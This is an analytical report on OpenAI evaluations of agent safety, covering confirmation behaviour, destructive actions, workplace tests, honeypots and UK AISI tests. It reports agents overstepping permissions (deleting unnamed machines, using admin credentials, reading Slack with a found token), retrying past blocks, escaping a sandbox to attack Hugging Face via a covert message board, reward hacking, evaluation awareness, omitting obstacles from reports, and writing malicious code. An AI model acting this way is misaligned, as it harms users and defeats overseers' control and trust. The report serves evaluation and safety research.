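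*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), a paper by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, defines "confirmation hacking" as seeking needless confirmation or clarification instead of completing the task. The name resembles "reward hacking," in which a model finds a way to score well in training without doing what its trainers wanted. A model could learn to ask "Shall I go ahead?" when it should be doing the work, because a question looks considerate and a grader may not mark it down. The extra question can be called deceptive because it leads the user to think that the task can't continue without an answer.

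The label fits some cases better than others. A model that asks because it has misread the policy isn't deceiving anyone, and the published definition does not require intent to mislead.

To measure the behavior, Williams and colleagues used real ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. They cut each conversation off after a user's message, had the new model write the next reply, and used another model to label that reply. This gave them a forecast of the new model's behavior, which they could compare with its actual behavior after release. The rates below are per 100,000 replies.

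| | Needless confirmations |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, in actual use | 45.0 |
| GPT-5.4, forecast | 22.6 |
| GPT-5.4, in actual use | 17.6 |

The behavior became rarer, falling from about one reply in 2,200 to one in 5,700. The forecast got the direction right and was too high by a factor of about 1.3, compared with a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all the behaviors, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). OpenAI had improved its simulation after GPT-5.4 came out, but the researchers finalized this forecast before they looked at the results from actual use.

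However, these figures are weak evidence about computer-use agents. Williams and colleagues excluded traffic from Codex and from the API, which developers use to build their own agents. Their rate is also a share of all replies, whereas precision is a share of requests, and most replies in a chat don't involve deciding whether to ask. Training that made an agent ask too often at checkouts could improve its score on the confirmation test while barely changing its rate in ordinary chats.

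For GPT-5.6, OpenAI built a test called Confirmation Consent, in which an agent with tools has a task it could simply carry out, and no policy or ambiguity requires it to ask first. OpenAI used the test to find out whether a monitor could detect needless requests for confirmation by reading the model's reasoning. It did not publish how often the agent made such requests.

Asking fewer questions can also leave a model without information it needs. On a set of health conversations, OpenAI found that GPT-5.4 sought much less context from users than GPT-5.2. GPT-5.4 gave more precise answers when it already had enough information, but was worse at asking for information that might be missing. A computer-use agent faces much the same trade-off, except that it may delete something before anyone can correct it.

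### Avoiding destruction and undoing work

OpenAI tests for such deletions mainly in coding, where a request that sounds harmless can involve a dangerous command. For example, "reset the branch" means returning a project to an earlier version, which may erase changes that nobody has saved to the project's history. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI's coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they encountered edits the user had made while the models were working.

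OpenAI therefore trained GPT-5.3-Codex alongside a simulated user who kept making conflicting edits, and rewarded the model for leaving those edits alone. It also added instructions to the command-line version of Codex that told the model to clear up conflicts with the user before continuing. The March and April cards added two more scores, from long, difficult rollouts in which the agent had to undo its own changes while keeping the user's.

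| Model (higher scores are better) | Avoiding destructive actions | Perfect reversion | User work preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.57 |

The first test is easier because an agent can often pass by leaving things alone, whereas reversion requires it to choose correctly what to destroy. For example, an agent might spend two hours changing 30 files while its user corrects three of them by hand. The user then asks it to undo everything it did. Resetting the whole folder would erase the user's corrections, but skipping the three files would leave some of the agent's own changes in place. To undo only its own work, the agent has to track who changed which lines over hundreds of steps, and a single mistake presumably rules out a "perfect" reversion.

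The two skills are largely unrelated. GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, was 12 points better than its predecessor at avoiding destructive actions but worse on both of the other measures.

GPT-5.5's perfect reversions rose by 34 points over GPT-5.4, but its score for preserving user work rose by only four. If the second score is the share of rollouts in which all the user's work survived, GPT-5.5 still damaged some of that work in 43% of rollouts. OpenAI designed these rollouts to be challenging, so the rate in everyday use is presumably much lower. Another result in the card points to a similar weakness. When OpenAI replayed its employees' coding sessions with GPT-5.5, the model was more likely than GPT-5.4 to treat existing work as its own, though nearly all the misbehavior in those replays was of low severity.

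### GPT-5.6 without the cautious prompt

OpenAI kept the destructive-action test for GPT-5.6 but changed what it reported. It disclosed that it had tested and deployed earlier models with extra instructions designed to prevent overwriting. The scores from 0.76 to 0.90 therefore reflect how the models behaved with those instructions. Developers who used the same models with different instructions had less reason to expect similar scores.

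OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 to avoid overwriting without relying on that prompt, and to work more autonomously. It also added a score that counts a run as a success only if the agent avoids overwriting and completes the task. Without the second condition, an agent could succeed by doing nothing.

| | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoided overwriting | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
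| Avoided overwriting and completed the task correctly | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.32 |

OpenAI describes Sol's avoidance score as "slightly below" GPT-5.5's. Sol failed in 17% of runs, about 40% more often than GPT-5.5, which failed in 12%. Sol matched GPT-5.5 on the combined score because it completed slightly more of the tasks in which it did no damage. OpenAI doesn't state whether GPT-5.5 had the cautious prompt in this comparison. If it did, some of the gap may come from the prompt. OpenAI no longer reports scores for reversion and for preserving user work, where GPT-5.5 had been weak, alongside these results.

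Actual use produced worse examples. In one case at OpenAI, a user authorized Sol to delete three virtual machines, which are simulated computers running on a server. Sol could not find machines with those names where it looked, so it picked three others without asking, shut down the processes running on them and removed working files. It later acknowledged that unsaved work on one of them might be lost. A test that only checks whether the agent asks before deleting could easily miss this failure, because the user had approved a deletion and Sol extended that approval to machines the user never named.

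OpenAI attributes such behavior partly to overeagerness and partly to the model's assumption that an action is allowed unless someone has clearly prohibited it. That assumption is a particular problem for configurable policies, because a developer who forgets to mention virtual machines probably didn't mean to give the agent unrestricted use of them.

The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 also deleted users' files in "a handful" of cases when it ran with full access and no sandbox, which normally confines an agent to certain folders. The model tried to overwrite a setting for a temporary directory and deleted the user's home directory instead. OpenAI called this an honest mistake that should not happen even in unprotected mode. It promised extra safeguards and began steering developers toward safer permission settings.

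## Unauthorized actions and stopping in GPT-6 Astra's workplace tests

Until July 2026, OpenAI's confirmation scores measured whether an agent asked before taking a risky step. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, OpenAI instead reported how often the agent spent money without authority, leaked data, sent a message it shouldn't have or did other damage. An agent can avoid these outcomes by asking the user first or by finding a route that needs no approval, and both earn the same score.

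Measuring outcomes catches some failures that confirmation recall misses. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wrong virtual machines after its user had approved the deletion of three others. But a low rate of bad outcomes doesn't show that the agent asks whenever the policy requires it. The two measures can also give very different impressions of the same model. Sol scored 0.98 in July for asking before financial transactions, but its rate of unauthorized transactions was 7.4% in the September tests, with a confirmation policy in its instructions. The September tasks were probably harder, so the figures don't contradict each other, but a company that had read only the July score would have had little warning of the September result.

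### Simulated workplaces with a safe way to finish

OpenAI placed the agents in realistic workplace applications for messaging, email, web browsing, project management and sales. It deliberately made the tasks adversarial, with ambiguous instructions, resources that resembled each other and complicated permissions. Every task could still be completed safely.

A hypothetical task shows how these factors can combine. A sales manager asks the agent to send the new price list to Harbor. The shared drive contains one list for customers and another that shows the company's profit margins, and two customers have Harbor in their names. The agent's account can open both lists and email both customers. If the agent sends the list with profit margins, it leaks confidential data, even though no attacker misled it and the manager did ask for an email. The safe choice might be to read the notes on the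 account or ask the manager which Harbor she means.

Because a safe route exists, the agent never has to choose between causing harm and giving up, which makes failures easier to interpret. However, OpenAI doesn't report how often the agents finished their tasks. An agent that always stopped at the first doubt, or kept asking its user needless questions, would have a misaligned outcome rate of 0%. The workplace results include no score like the July overwriting score that also required the agent to complete the task.

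### Misaligned outcomes with and without the confirmation policy

OpenAI ran each model with and without the confirmation policy, which users get by default. Lower rates are better.

| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall misaligned outcome rate | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorized transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
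| Data exfiltration (leaks) | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorized external communication | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Security weakening | 8.1% | 1.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Service disruption | 0.8% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Circumventing restrictions | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Several categories have higher rates than the overall rate. That would be impossible if all the rates had the same denominator, since every unauthorized transaction is also a misaligned outcome. OpenAI presumably calculated each category's rate only over the tasks that could lead to that outcome. The overall rate therefore depends on the mix of tasks. Without the policy, for example, every model's overall rate would have been higher if more tasks had involved purchases. For this reason, and because OpenAI designed the tasks to provoke failures, Astra's 3.0%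 is not an estimate of its failure rate in ordinary office work.

Astra's overall rate is 82% lower than Sol's without the policy and about 62% lower with it, the condition that most customers will experience. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a summary for the launch, lists data loss among the harms that Astra is significantly less likely to cause. The workplace table supports this only for the models without the policy, because with it both models had a 0.0% rate of destructive actions.

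### How much the policy adds for each model

The policy cut misaligned outcomes by 57% for Sol and by about as much for the other two GPT-5.6 models, with Luna's rate falling from 19.7% to 7.2% and Terra's from 13.5% to 5.7%. The cut for Astra was only 12%, but Astra's rate without the policy was already lower than that of any GPT-5.6 model with it. In 1,000 runs, the policy would prevent about 108 misaligned outcomes with Sol and four with Astra.

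Training probably accounts for much of this. OpenAI trained Astra to be careful with consequential actions, so it may already pause in most cases where written rules would make it pause. A confirmation policy may also not easily prevent the remaining failures. An agent that has picked the wrong Harbor may not ask for confirmation, because the action appears to match the manager's request. The results by category fit this explanation. The need for approval is obvious before a payment, and the policy cut Sol's unauthorized transactions by 81%. It cut Sol's leaks by only 38% and did not reduce Astra's leaks.

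OpenAI compared its default policy with no policy, so the table doesn't show that Astra is safe to run under a looser policy written by a developer. An agent with no instructions about payments may behave quite differently from one told to go ahead with them.

OpenAI doesn't publish the number of runs either, so outsiders can't calculate margins of error. Sol's 0.2% rate for circumventing restrictions implies a category of about 400 runs or more, if each run counted equally, because a single failure in a smaller category would round to at least 0.3%. The rise in Astra's leaks from 4.3% to 4.5% is no evidence that the policy makes leaks more likely, since it would amount to one extra leak in a category of 500 runs.

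The small improvement in Astra's overall rate could be noise. To distinguish 3.4% from 3.0% with 95% confidence, OpenAI would need roughly 15,000 runs per condition. For Sol's drop from 18.8% to 8.0%, about 75 runs per condition would be enough. Both counts assume independent runs, but repeated attempts at the same task are not independent, so the real requirements are higher. The policy clearly helps Sol, but it is unclear whether it helps Astra on these tasks.

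### Retrying after a denial and working around a warning

OpenAI separately tested whether agents accept a refusal. In the Auto-review test, which starts just after a second model has blocked a command, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the block in 5% of runs at maximum reasoning effort. It nearly always retried much the same command, despite an instruction in the denial message not to. In 0.3% of runs, it exploited gaps in a badly configured Auto-review.

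GPT-6 Astra made no such attempts. This result is more persuasive because OpenAI wrote the test after it had finished training Astra, so the model can't have been trained on it. But the number of runs again limits how much the result can show. Sol's 0.3% implies that the test had about 290 runs or more, and zero attempts in 290 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to 1%.

On September 22, OpenAI published results from a slightly updated version of the test and added scores for two more models in the family, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was now 7.3%, nearly 50% higher than before. Astra and GPT-6 Sol never tried to get around the block, while GPT-6 Luna tried but never succeeded.

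The results were worse when the obstacle came from the environment, such as an "access denied" error or a notice about a content policy. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for another way to do the task in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. The difference is too large to be due to chance, even if OpenAI ran each model only 30 times.

The wording of the refusal may explain why Astra did so much better with Auto-review. Auto-review's denial includes a warning that the command is unsafe and an instruction to avoid similar ones. With an "access denied" error, the agent has to work out whether the block is deliberate or a fault. Looking for another copy of a file seems helpful if a colleague forgot to share the folder, but it defeats the restriction if the colleague restricted the folder on purpose. OpenAI wants the agent to respect the warning in every test case, but notes that most of the stakes were low and that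 the product's other safeguards would plausibly stop many of the workarounds.

An agent may also ask for permission and then fail to wait for it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tested Astra in simulated hacking exercises, found that Astra often tried to ask the user before certain actions (81%) but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages (27%). In some of those cases, its reasoning identified the messages as automated. According to OpenAI's launch announcement, Astra can ask a question in Codex while it continues with work that doesn't depend on the reply, and if no reply comes, it proceeds on sensible assumptions "where appropriate." An agent that misjudges when this is appropriate could pass a test of whether it asks for permission and still act without approval.

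### Dots and permissions that change

On September 29, OpenAI launched dots, always-on agents that run on GPT-6 Astra. Each dot has its own cloud computer and browser, handles recurring work, and follows up by text message, email or Slack. An agent like this can lose permission partway through a job. For example, a manager may give it access to the payroll folder on Monday and withdraw it on Wednesday.

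OpenAI reran its stopping tests with simulated deadlines from four minutes to one year to see whether long assignments weaken an agent's restraint. Astra had tools to check the time and to wait. It completed no prohibited action in the Auto-review test at any deadline. In the warnings test, its workaround rate was 17.2% at four minutes and 15.0% at one year. OpenAI cautions that Astra spent less simulated time on its tasks when it had a year, so the rate may have been lower because it did less, rather than because it heeded warnings more.

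OpenAI then built a test in which something changes partway through a task, such as the user revoking a permission or narrowing what the agent may do. The agent has to notice the change and stop any action that is no longer authorized. Dots passed 45 of 49 episodes (91.8%), including all 17 in which a permission explicitly changed. The boundaries were somewhat ambiguous in the four episodes that OpenAI flagged.

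OpenAI published the counts here, so readers can calculate the uncertainty. Four failures in 49 episodes are compatible with a true failure rate between 2% and 20%. For explicit changes, 17 passes out of 17 are compatible with a failure rate of up to 16%. These results are encouraging for a first test but weak support for leaving an agent unsupervised with a payroll folder. Dots passed 28 of the other 32 episodes, so, as with warnings, it seems to have more trouble with limits it has to infer.

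Another test focused on such limits. Dots worked through an initial task, five or ten related tasks, and a final one, all in the same environment. Their permissions often changed between tasks without the user saying so, and they had to infer the new limits from business records, earlier decisions and common sense. OpenAI found no severe violations. Moderate violations, such as carrying information from one task into an unrelated one or editing a shared document, occurred in 8.6% of runs with five intervening tasks and 19.7% of runs with ten.

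Even if the risk were the same for every task, a rate of 8.6% over seven tasks would rise to about 14% over twelve, because the agent has more chances to slip. The observed rate was higher, at 19.7%, possibly because an agent with a longer history has more old material to mix up. OpenAI doesn't give the number of runs, so the excess could also be chance. In either case, an agent that works for weeks will go through far more than twelve tasks. When OpenAI gave the agent an explicit reasoning budget, results improved in the twelve-task version but not in the seven-task version.

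OpenAI also ran dots on a harder selection of its workplace tasks and found severe misalignment in 0.84% of cases, slightly below the rate for the same model in Codex. That rate covers only severe outcomes, so it can't be compared with the 3.0% in the workplace table. The dots also had a different confirmation policy from Codex, and their harness gave it higher priority. OpenAI changed the policy and its priority together, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of either.

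Two further tests tried to mislead the agents. In one, notifications encouraged dots to jump to conclusions or take inappropriate actions, and OpenAI recorded no misaligned behavior in 151 tasks. In the other, a dot received 500 emails in each of 100 runs. Each run included 166 attack emails from an attacker that had the dot's confirmation policy, and none succeeded. In the runs that OpenAI inspected, dots commonly withheld the risky action and notified or asked the user. Emails within a run share one agent and one history, so the 16,600 attack emails are weaker evidence than 16,600 independent attempts would be. Counted by runs, the result is compatible with a successful attack in up to 3% of them.

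Human testers found problems with how dots handled sensitive disclosures and asked for confirmation. OpenAI rewrote the confirmation policy and retested some of the scenarios, including ones in which the user had told the dot never to ask permission. It reports that the changes mitigated the problems in those scenarios, but not how often the agent failed before or after the changes.

### Auto-review's recall on disallowed actions

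Auto-review is supposed to catch any unauthorized action a dot attempts through the commands it checks. OpenAI measured its recall, the share of disallowed actions that it blocked. To create test cases, OpenAI had GPT-6 Astra edit records of OpenAI employees' dots so that an allowed action became disallowed, for example by deleting the part of a message in which the user gave permission. The test set had 30 cases for each of six categories, including destructive actions, financial commitments and ambiguous authorization.

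OpenAI presents Auto-review's recall in charts and gives no figures in the text. It describes recall as generally good and slightly weaker for ambiguous authorization. It doesn't expect a perfect score because many of the cases are borderline by design. With only 30 cases per category, small differences between categories could be due to chance. For example, if Auto-review blocked 27 of 30, its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 73% to 98%.

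The weak category, ambiguous limits, matters more than its size suggests because dots also made mistakes there. A second model adds the most protection when it makes different mistakes from the first, since an action goes through if both misread the same vague permission.

OpenAI also replayed 5,000 unedited employee requests to see how often Auto-review blocked ordinary work. The test is a rough check on needless interruptions, though some requests may have deserved a denial.

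### A simulation on 54,218 coding tasks

All of these tests use situations that OpenAI designed to be difficult. To estimate how often Astra would misbehave in ordinary work, OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its employees' use of Codex. As in its forecasts for ChatGPT, it had GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each write a new last turn for every conversation. Another model simulated the tools' responses, and a monitor graded the severity of the behavior from 0 to 4. Severity 3 means a reasonable user would probably not have expected the action and would strongly object to it.

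Astra received 34 flags at severity 3 or above, about one in 1,600 tasks, compared with 73 for Sol, or one in 740. Neither received a flag at severity 4, which OpenAI reserves for actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan. Milder flags, at severity 1 or 2, fell from 19.46% of tasks to 13.62%, but flags for searching for credentials became more frequent.

In one of the severe cases, a user asked Astra to add fake users to a workspace for testing. When the normal interface denied access, Astra used an administrator's connection to create the users directly in the database, without asking. The warnings test measures much the same behavior, but this case occurred in a realistic task that nobody had designed as a trap.

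The drop in severe flags is unlikely to be due to chance. If the two sets of flags are treated as separate samples, the true reduction is probably between 30% and 70%. A more serious concern is that the monitor judged misalignment from the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found in other tests that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there. Some of the drop may therefore reflect missing evidence in Astra's reasoning rather than better behavior. Astra's reasoning also more often showed evaluation awareness, but excluding tasks where either model voiced it changed the reduction in severe flags only slightly, from 53% to 57%.

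Sol is also a weak baseline. In July, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 had a greater tendency than GPT-5.5 to go beyond the user's intent in coding tasks. Halving Sol's rate reverses some of that increase, but OpenAI didn't include GPT-5.5 in the comparison, so it's unclear whether Astra is better than the model before Sol.

### Impossible tasks and endless browsing

An agent can also fail to stop when nobody has refused it anything. If a shoe no longer exists in the user's size, the agent may search shop after shop for hours, run up costs and never report that the task can't be done. OpenAI's alignment tests for GPT-6 Astra don't measure this, and neither do the confirmation and refusal scores in OpenAI's earlier system cards.

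A few tests come close to measuring when an agent gives up. The ExploitGym honeypot uses problems that may be impossible, but an agent passes even if it works on them forever, as long as it doesn't take the bait. The Broken Search Tool test gives the agent a task that would normally require a web search, makes the search tool unavailable, and checks whether the agent's final message admits this. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to admit it in 77.8% of runs and Astra in 1.6%. That is a large improvement in honesty, but OpenAI scores only the message the agent writes after it stops, so the result doesn't show how long the agent takes to give up.

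Astra spent less simulated time on its tasks when given a year to complete them, which hints that it doesn't just fill the time available. But OpenAI gives no durations, and a deadline is itself a reason to stop.

A direct test would need to mix impossible tasks with hard but solvable ones and record when the agent gave up on each. Without the solvable tasks, an agent that quit at the first difficulty would score best. Developers face the same trade-off in training. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, OpenAI had to weigh making GPT-6.1 Astra more persistent against keeping it from unauthorized actions.

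### GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November and published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on November 17. According to the card's summary of the alignment results, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, both models performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most tests, particularly those of agentic work, but were more likely to omit known obstacles when they reported on what they had done. The summary covers the tests as a group, so either model may have done better or worse than GPT-6 Astra on any one of them, including the Auto-review and warnings tests.

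The omissions bear directly on stopping. Suppose an agent compiling a sales report gets an "access denied" error for one region's figures and rightly leaves them alone. If it then delivers the report without mentioning the gap, its user may make decisions based on incomplete numbers. OpenAI appears to have been watching for this already, since *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), its October update, includes a test called Blocker Deception alongside the Auto-review and warnings tests.

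thezvi takes a gloomy view of the similar scores, arguing that they indicate lost ground because evaluations are likely to become more misleading over time. The card's summary lends this some support, since GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra did.

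## GPT-6 Astra's honeypot tests

OpenAI built its ExploitGym honeypot after its own agents escaped from a security test in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The honeypot gives a model much the same opportunity under controlled conditions. GPT-5.6 Sol took that opportunity in more than half of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra never did. However, in a simulation built by outside testers, Astra attacked unauthorized targets more often than Sol.

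### The Hugging Face incident

Willison (2026) dates the academic paper behind ExploitGym's hacking problems to May 11, two months before the break-in. OpenAI was running ExploitGym on GPT-5.6 Sol and on an internal research model that it had trained to be highly persistent and did not plan to release. It had switched off the safeguards that would block such work for customers to measure what the models could do, and it relied on a sandbox with no direct internet access to contain them.

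According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents got out on July 8 through a shared service that supplied their software packages. Some of them inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions to their tasks, and between July 11 and July 13 they broke into parts of its production systems. The research model did most of this, but Sol also took part. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI linked the break-in to its own agents on July 20 and said so publicly the next day.

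Nobody had given the agents a way to work together, but they did so by using the package service as a message board, where they left each other requests, tools and stolen credentials. Redwood Research, a safety research group that reviewed the transcripts, counted about 1,200 agents that posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 that attacked Hugging Face. The evaluation group METR also investigated. It took no payment from OpenAI but used roughly $400,000 worth of API credits that OpenAI provided (METR, 2026).

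OpenAI had an earlier warning on June 27, when a monitoring tool detected agents scanning the company's research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run that was using the package service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

Tasks that may have no solution were a large part of the cause. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had solved in OpenAI's testing. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were also more likely to join the board when OpenAI let them reason for longer.

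Training also contributed. OpenAI found that it had sometimes rewarded models for reaching answers in unintended ways, such as copying a hidden reference solution. Such cheating became more common over the training runs that led to the research model.

### A second flag outside the task

The honeypot recreates the main conditions of the incident. The problems are so hard that honest attempts nearly always fail, and a second flag is within reach but outside the assigned task. One of the two services OpenAI planted is a package registry, the same kind of system the agents took over in July. Nothing blocks the agent from attacking it, but OpenAI expects a well-aligned model to recognize for itself that the service is off limits.

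OpenAI published honeypot test results with the system card on September 3 and ran a slightly updated version of the tests for the September 22 appendix. All figures are for maximum reasoning effort without the production safeguards against hacking.

| Model | Attacked the honeypot (Sept. 3) | Attacked the honeypot (Sept. 22) | Attack succeeded (Sept. 22) | Solved the assigned problem (Sept. 22) |
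|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.4% | 59.6% | 53.0% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | not tested | 19.7% | 9.9% | not stated |
| GPT-6 Sol | not tested | 0% | 0% | not stated |
| GPT-6 Luna | not tested | 0% | 0% | not stated |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.3% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's rate rose by about four points between the versions. OpenAI doesn't explain the rise, but it may have counted differently. In the main card it describes Sol's behavior as a "substantial attack" on the honeypot, while in the appendix it counts attempts.

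Sol captured the planted flag about 180 times as often as the real one. Its attacks succeeded 89% of the time, compared with about half for GPT-5.6 Luna. Luna's lower attack rate may therefore reflect weaker hacking skills as much as restraint. Lack of skill can't explain Astra's rate of zero, since Astra is considerably better at hacking than Sol.

OpenAI does not report how often Astra noticed the planted service in the honeypot test, although it reports how often each model discovered the message board in a related test. An agent that never came across the service would also score zero.

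Customers would see a smaller difference between the two models than these results show. In its incident report, OpenAI says that a model's propensity to compromise infrastructure in ExploitGym can drop more than 100-fold with ChatGPT's production harness and standing instructions. A 100-fold drop from Sol's 55.4% would mean an attack in about one run in 180. OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary, and "can drop" suggests that the effect was not always so large. In a post before Astra's release, OpenAI said it believed that the production safeguards of the time would have prevented the Hugging Face incident.

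### The planted message board

The simulated message board, with its notes urging agents to misbehave, recreates how the July agents had recruited each other. OpenAI repeatedly revised the setup to make bad behavior more likely. The last two columns cover only runs in which the agent found the board.

| Model | Found the board | Tried to communicate | Took the unauthorized action |
|---|---|---|---|
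| GPT-5.6 Sol | at least 96% | 84% | 52% |
| GPT-6 Astra | at least 96% | 27% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Sol | at least 96% | 26% | 11% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 76% | 0% | 0% |

Astra did well in these tests, but in about a quarter of runs it tried to communicate with what appeared to be other agents, though the user had neither asked for nor wanted this. It then followed none of the instructions in the notes.

GPT-6 Sol's result is more informative about honeypots in general. The model was developed with the same types of data and training as Astra and also scored zero on the ExploitGym honeypot, but it took the unauthorized action in 11% of runs on the message board test. OpenAI based both tests on the same incident. A company that had seen only GPT-6 Sol's honeypot score could easily have concluded that the model wouldn't take this kind of unauthorized action.

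OpenAI also checked the honeypot runs for signs of interest in other agents. In 43% of a sample of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol speculated about whether other agents were present and whether it could contact them. Astra considered this in under 4% of cases and "arguably attempted" contact in 0.2%.

### How much a zero can rule out

OpenAI doesn't state how many times it ran Astra on the honeypot. If the 0.2% contact rate covers all the runs, there were at least 400, because a single case in fewer runs would round to 0.3% or more. Zero attacks in 400 independent runs would be compatible with a true attack rate of up to 0.7% on these tasks.

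For other kinds of infrastructure, the sample is only the two planted services. Suppose Astra would reliably attack a share *p* of the services it might come across and reliably leave the rest alone. The chance that it leaves two randomly chosen services alone is (1 − *p*)², which stays above 5% until *p* reaches 78%. Tests on two services therefore do very little to rule out a share that high, though nobody has reason to think the share is anywhere near it.

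The choice of tasks strengthens the result in one respect, because agents tend to look for shortcuts when honest attempts fail, and Astra's attempts failed 98.7% of the time. But breaking into a separate server during a hacking test is a conspicuous violation, and the unauthorized opportunities in ordinary work are often much less obvious. In OpenAI's simulation of its employees' coding tasks, a user asked Astra to find out why a service was sending duplicate notifications. Astra looked in the service's settings, found a secret token that nobody had planted as bait, and used it without permission to read Slack messages as that service.

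OpenAI states that it did not build honeypot training environments to target this test or reproduce the incident. It did penalize cheating and unauthorized actions in other training tasks, and it presents the honeypot as a check on whether that training carries over to an unfamiliar opportunity for such behavior. This is a reasonable way to test generalization, but the honeypot is less clearly separate from training than the Auto-review and warnings tests. OpenAI wrote those tests after Astra had finished training, whereas it says only that it developed the honeypot after the incident.

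OpenAI added much of this explanation on September 9, six days after the release. In the revised card, OpenAI also warns that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings, and that readers should weigh the results alongside the remaining failures, evaluation awareness and the limits of monitoring. OpenAI's launch-day safety overview presents Astra as better aligned than Sol without mentioning evaluation awareness. In the card's current version of the same paragraph, OpenAI refers to the limitations that awareness introduces.

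### Reasoning about whether the task was impossible

OpenAI uses the term "verbalized metagaming" for written reasoning in which a model considers how it will be graded, rewarded or monitored. This covers more than evaluation awareness, since a model can know it is being tested without thinking about the grader. OpenAI writes that a test in which a model reasons this way can be treated much like one it saw during training.

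The honeypot is a weak test by that standard, because OpenAI found significantly more metagaming in it than in its simulation of ordinary coding work. Astra's reasoning was largely about whether OpenAI had made the task impossible on purpose.

An agent that believes its assigned problem has no solution, and that the graders know this, has little to gain from submitting a flag it found elsewhere, because the flag would only reveal that it had cheated. That belief could lead it to leave the planted service alone in the test, yet it might act differently in a customer's network, where a difficult job usually does have a solution.

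Two findings count against this explanation. GPT-5.6 Sol also metagamed on this test, and even reasoned about how the honeypot was built, but it still attacked in most runs. In July, tasks that looked impossible also made agents more likely to probe their sandbox. A model that suspects a test may still misbehave, so something else must have changed between Sol and Astra. Astra may have a stronger aversion to unauthorized actions, or a better sense of what graders would punish.

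OpenAI tried to tell these apart by measuring "oversight gaming," in which a model acts on its reasoning about oversight in a way that undermines what the test is meant to measure. It used another model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, as a monitor to read the reasoning in runs where the agent had behaved well. For the honeypot, it instructed the monitor not to count general awareness of being in an evaluation, or of a grader requiring a flag, as awareness of the honeypot. Across its evaluations and training data, OpenAI found that Astra's rates of metagaming and oversight gaming were sometimes higher than Sol's and sometimes lower. OpenAI acknowledges that the monitor can't establish what caused the behavior. The monitor also can read only the written reasoning.

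OpenAI could help settle the matter by planting the same flag next to problems that Astra solves perhaps a third of the time. Astra would then have less reason to believe that the task was impossible by design. If it still ignored the flag after many failed attempts, that belief could not explain why.

### UK AISI's simulated attacks

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested Astra before its release in a scenario with some of the same features. It based the scenario on real cases in which models had carried out supply chain attacks on open-source projects, trying to slip harmful code into software that other people install. In the scenario, the agent works on a difficult security challenge after earlier attempts have failed, and internet access seems to be on by accident. Other language models simulated the responses to everything the agent did, so it could not reach any real system.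 UK AISI also tested Astra without the classifiers that normally block this activity.

When UK AISI's instructions did not say whether Astra could use the internet, it went beyond the intended scope in 60 of 499 runs (12.0%). It wrote malicious code for projects unrelated to its task, invented identities to deceive developers, and made useful contributions first to gain their trust. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, Astra went beyond the scope in 2 of 500 runs (0.4%).

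The drop is encouraging because it shows that a clearer instruction can prevent most of the attacks. The true rate with explicit limits is probably below 1.5%. But this protection depends on someone thinking of the limit in advance. In a set of runs that UK AISI selected as more likely to go out of bounds, Astra's reasoning addressed the scope every time, and the model often went on to violate it, so these violations don't seem to be simple oversights.

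If Astra never attacked the honeypot because it generally respects unstated limits, these results are hard to explain, since the limit was also unstated in UK AISI's original version of its test. At the 12% rate, Astra would have attacked the honeypot about 48 times in 400 runs, so chance can't explain the difference. The type of target might explain it. The honeypot was part of the testing infrastructure, where OpenAI's models had cheated before, while UK AISI's simulated victims were strangers on the internet.

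On September 28, UK AISI published fuller results and reported that Astra carried out this kind of activity more often than OpenAI's earlier models. Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The GPT-5.5 figure comes from a smaller set of tests, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. Astra's rate is well above the 12% in OpenAI's card, presumably because UK AISI had since changed the test or the scoring.

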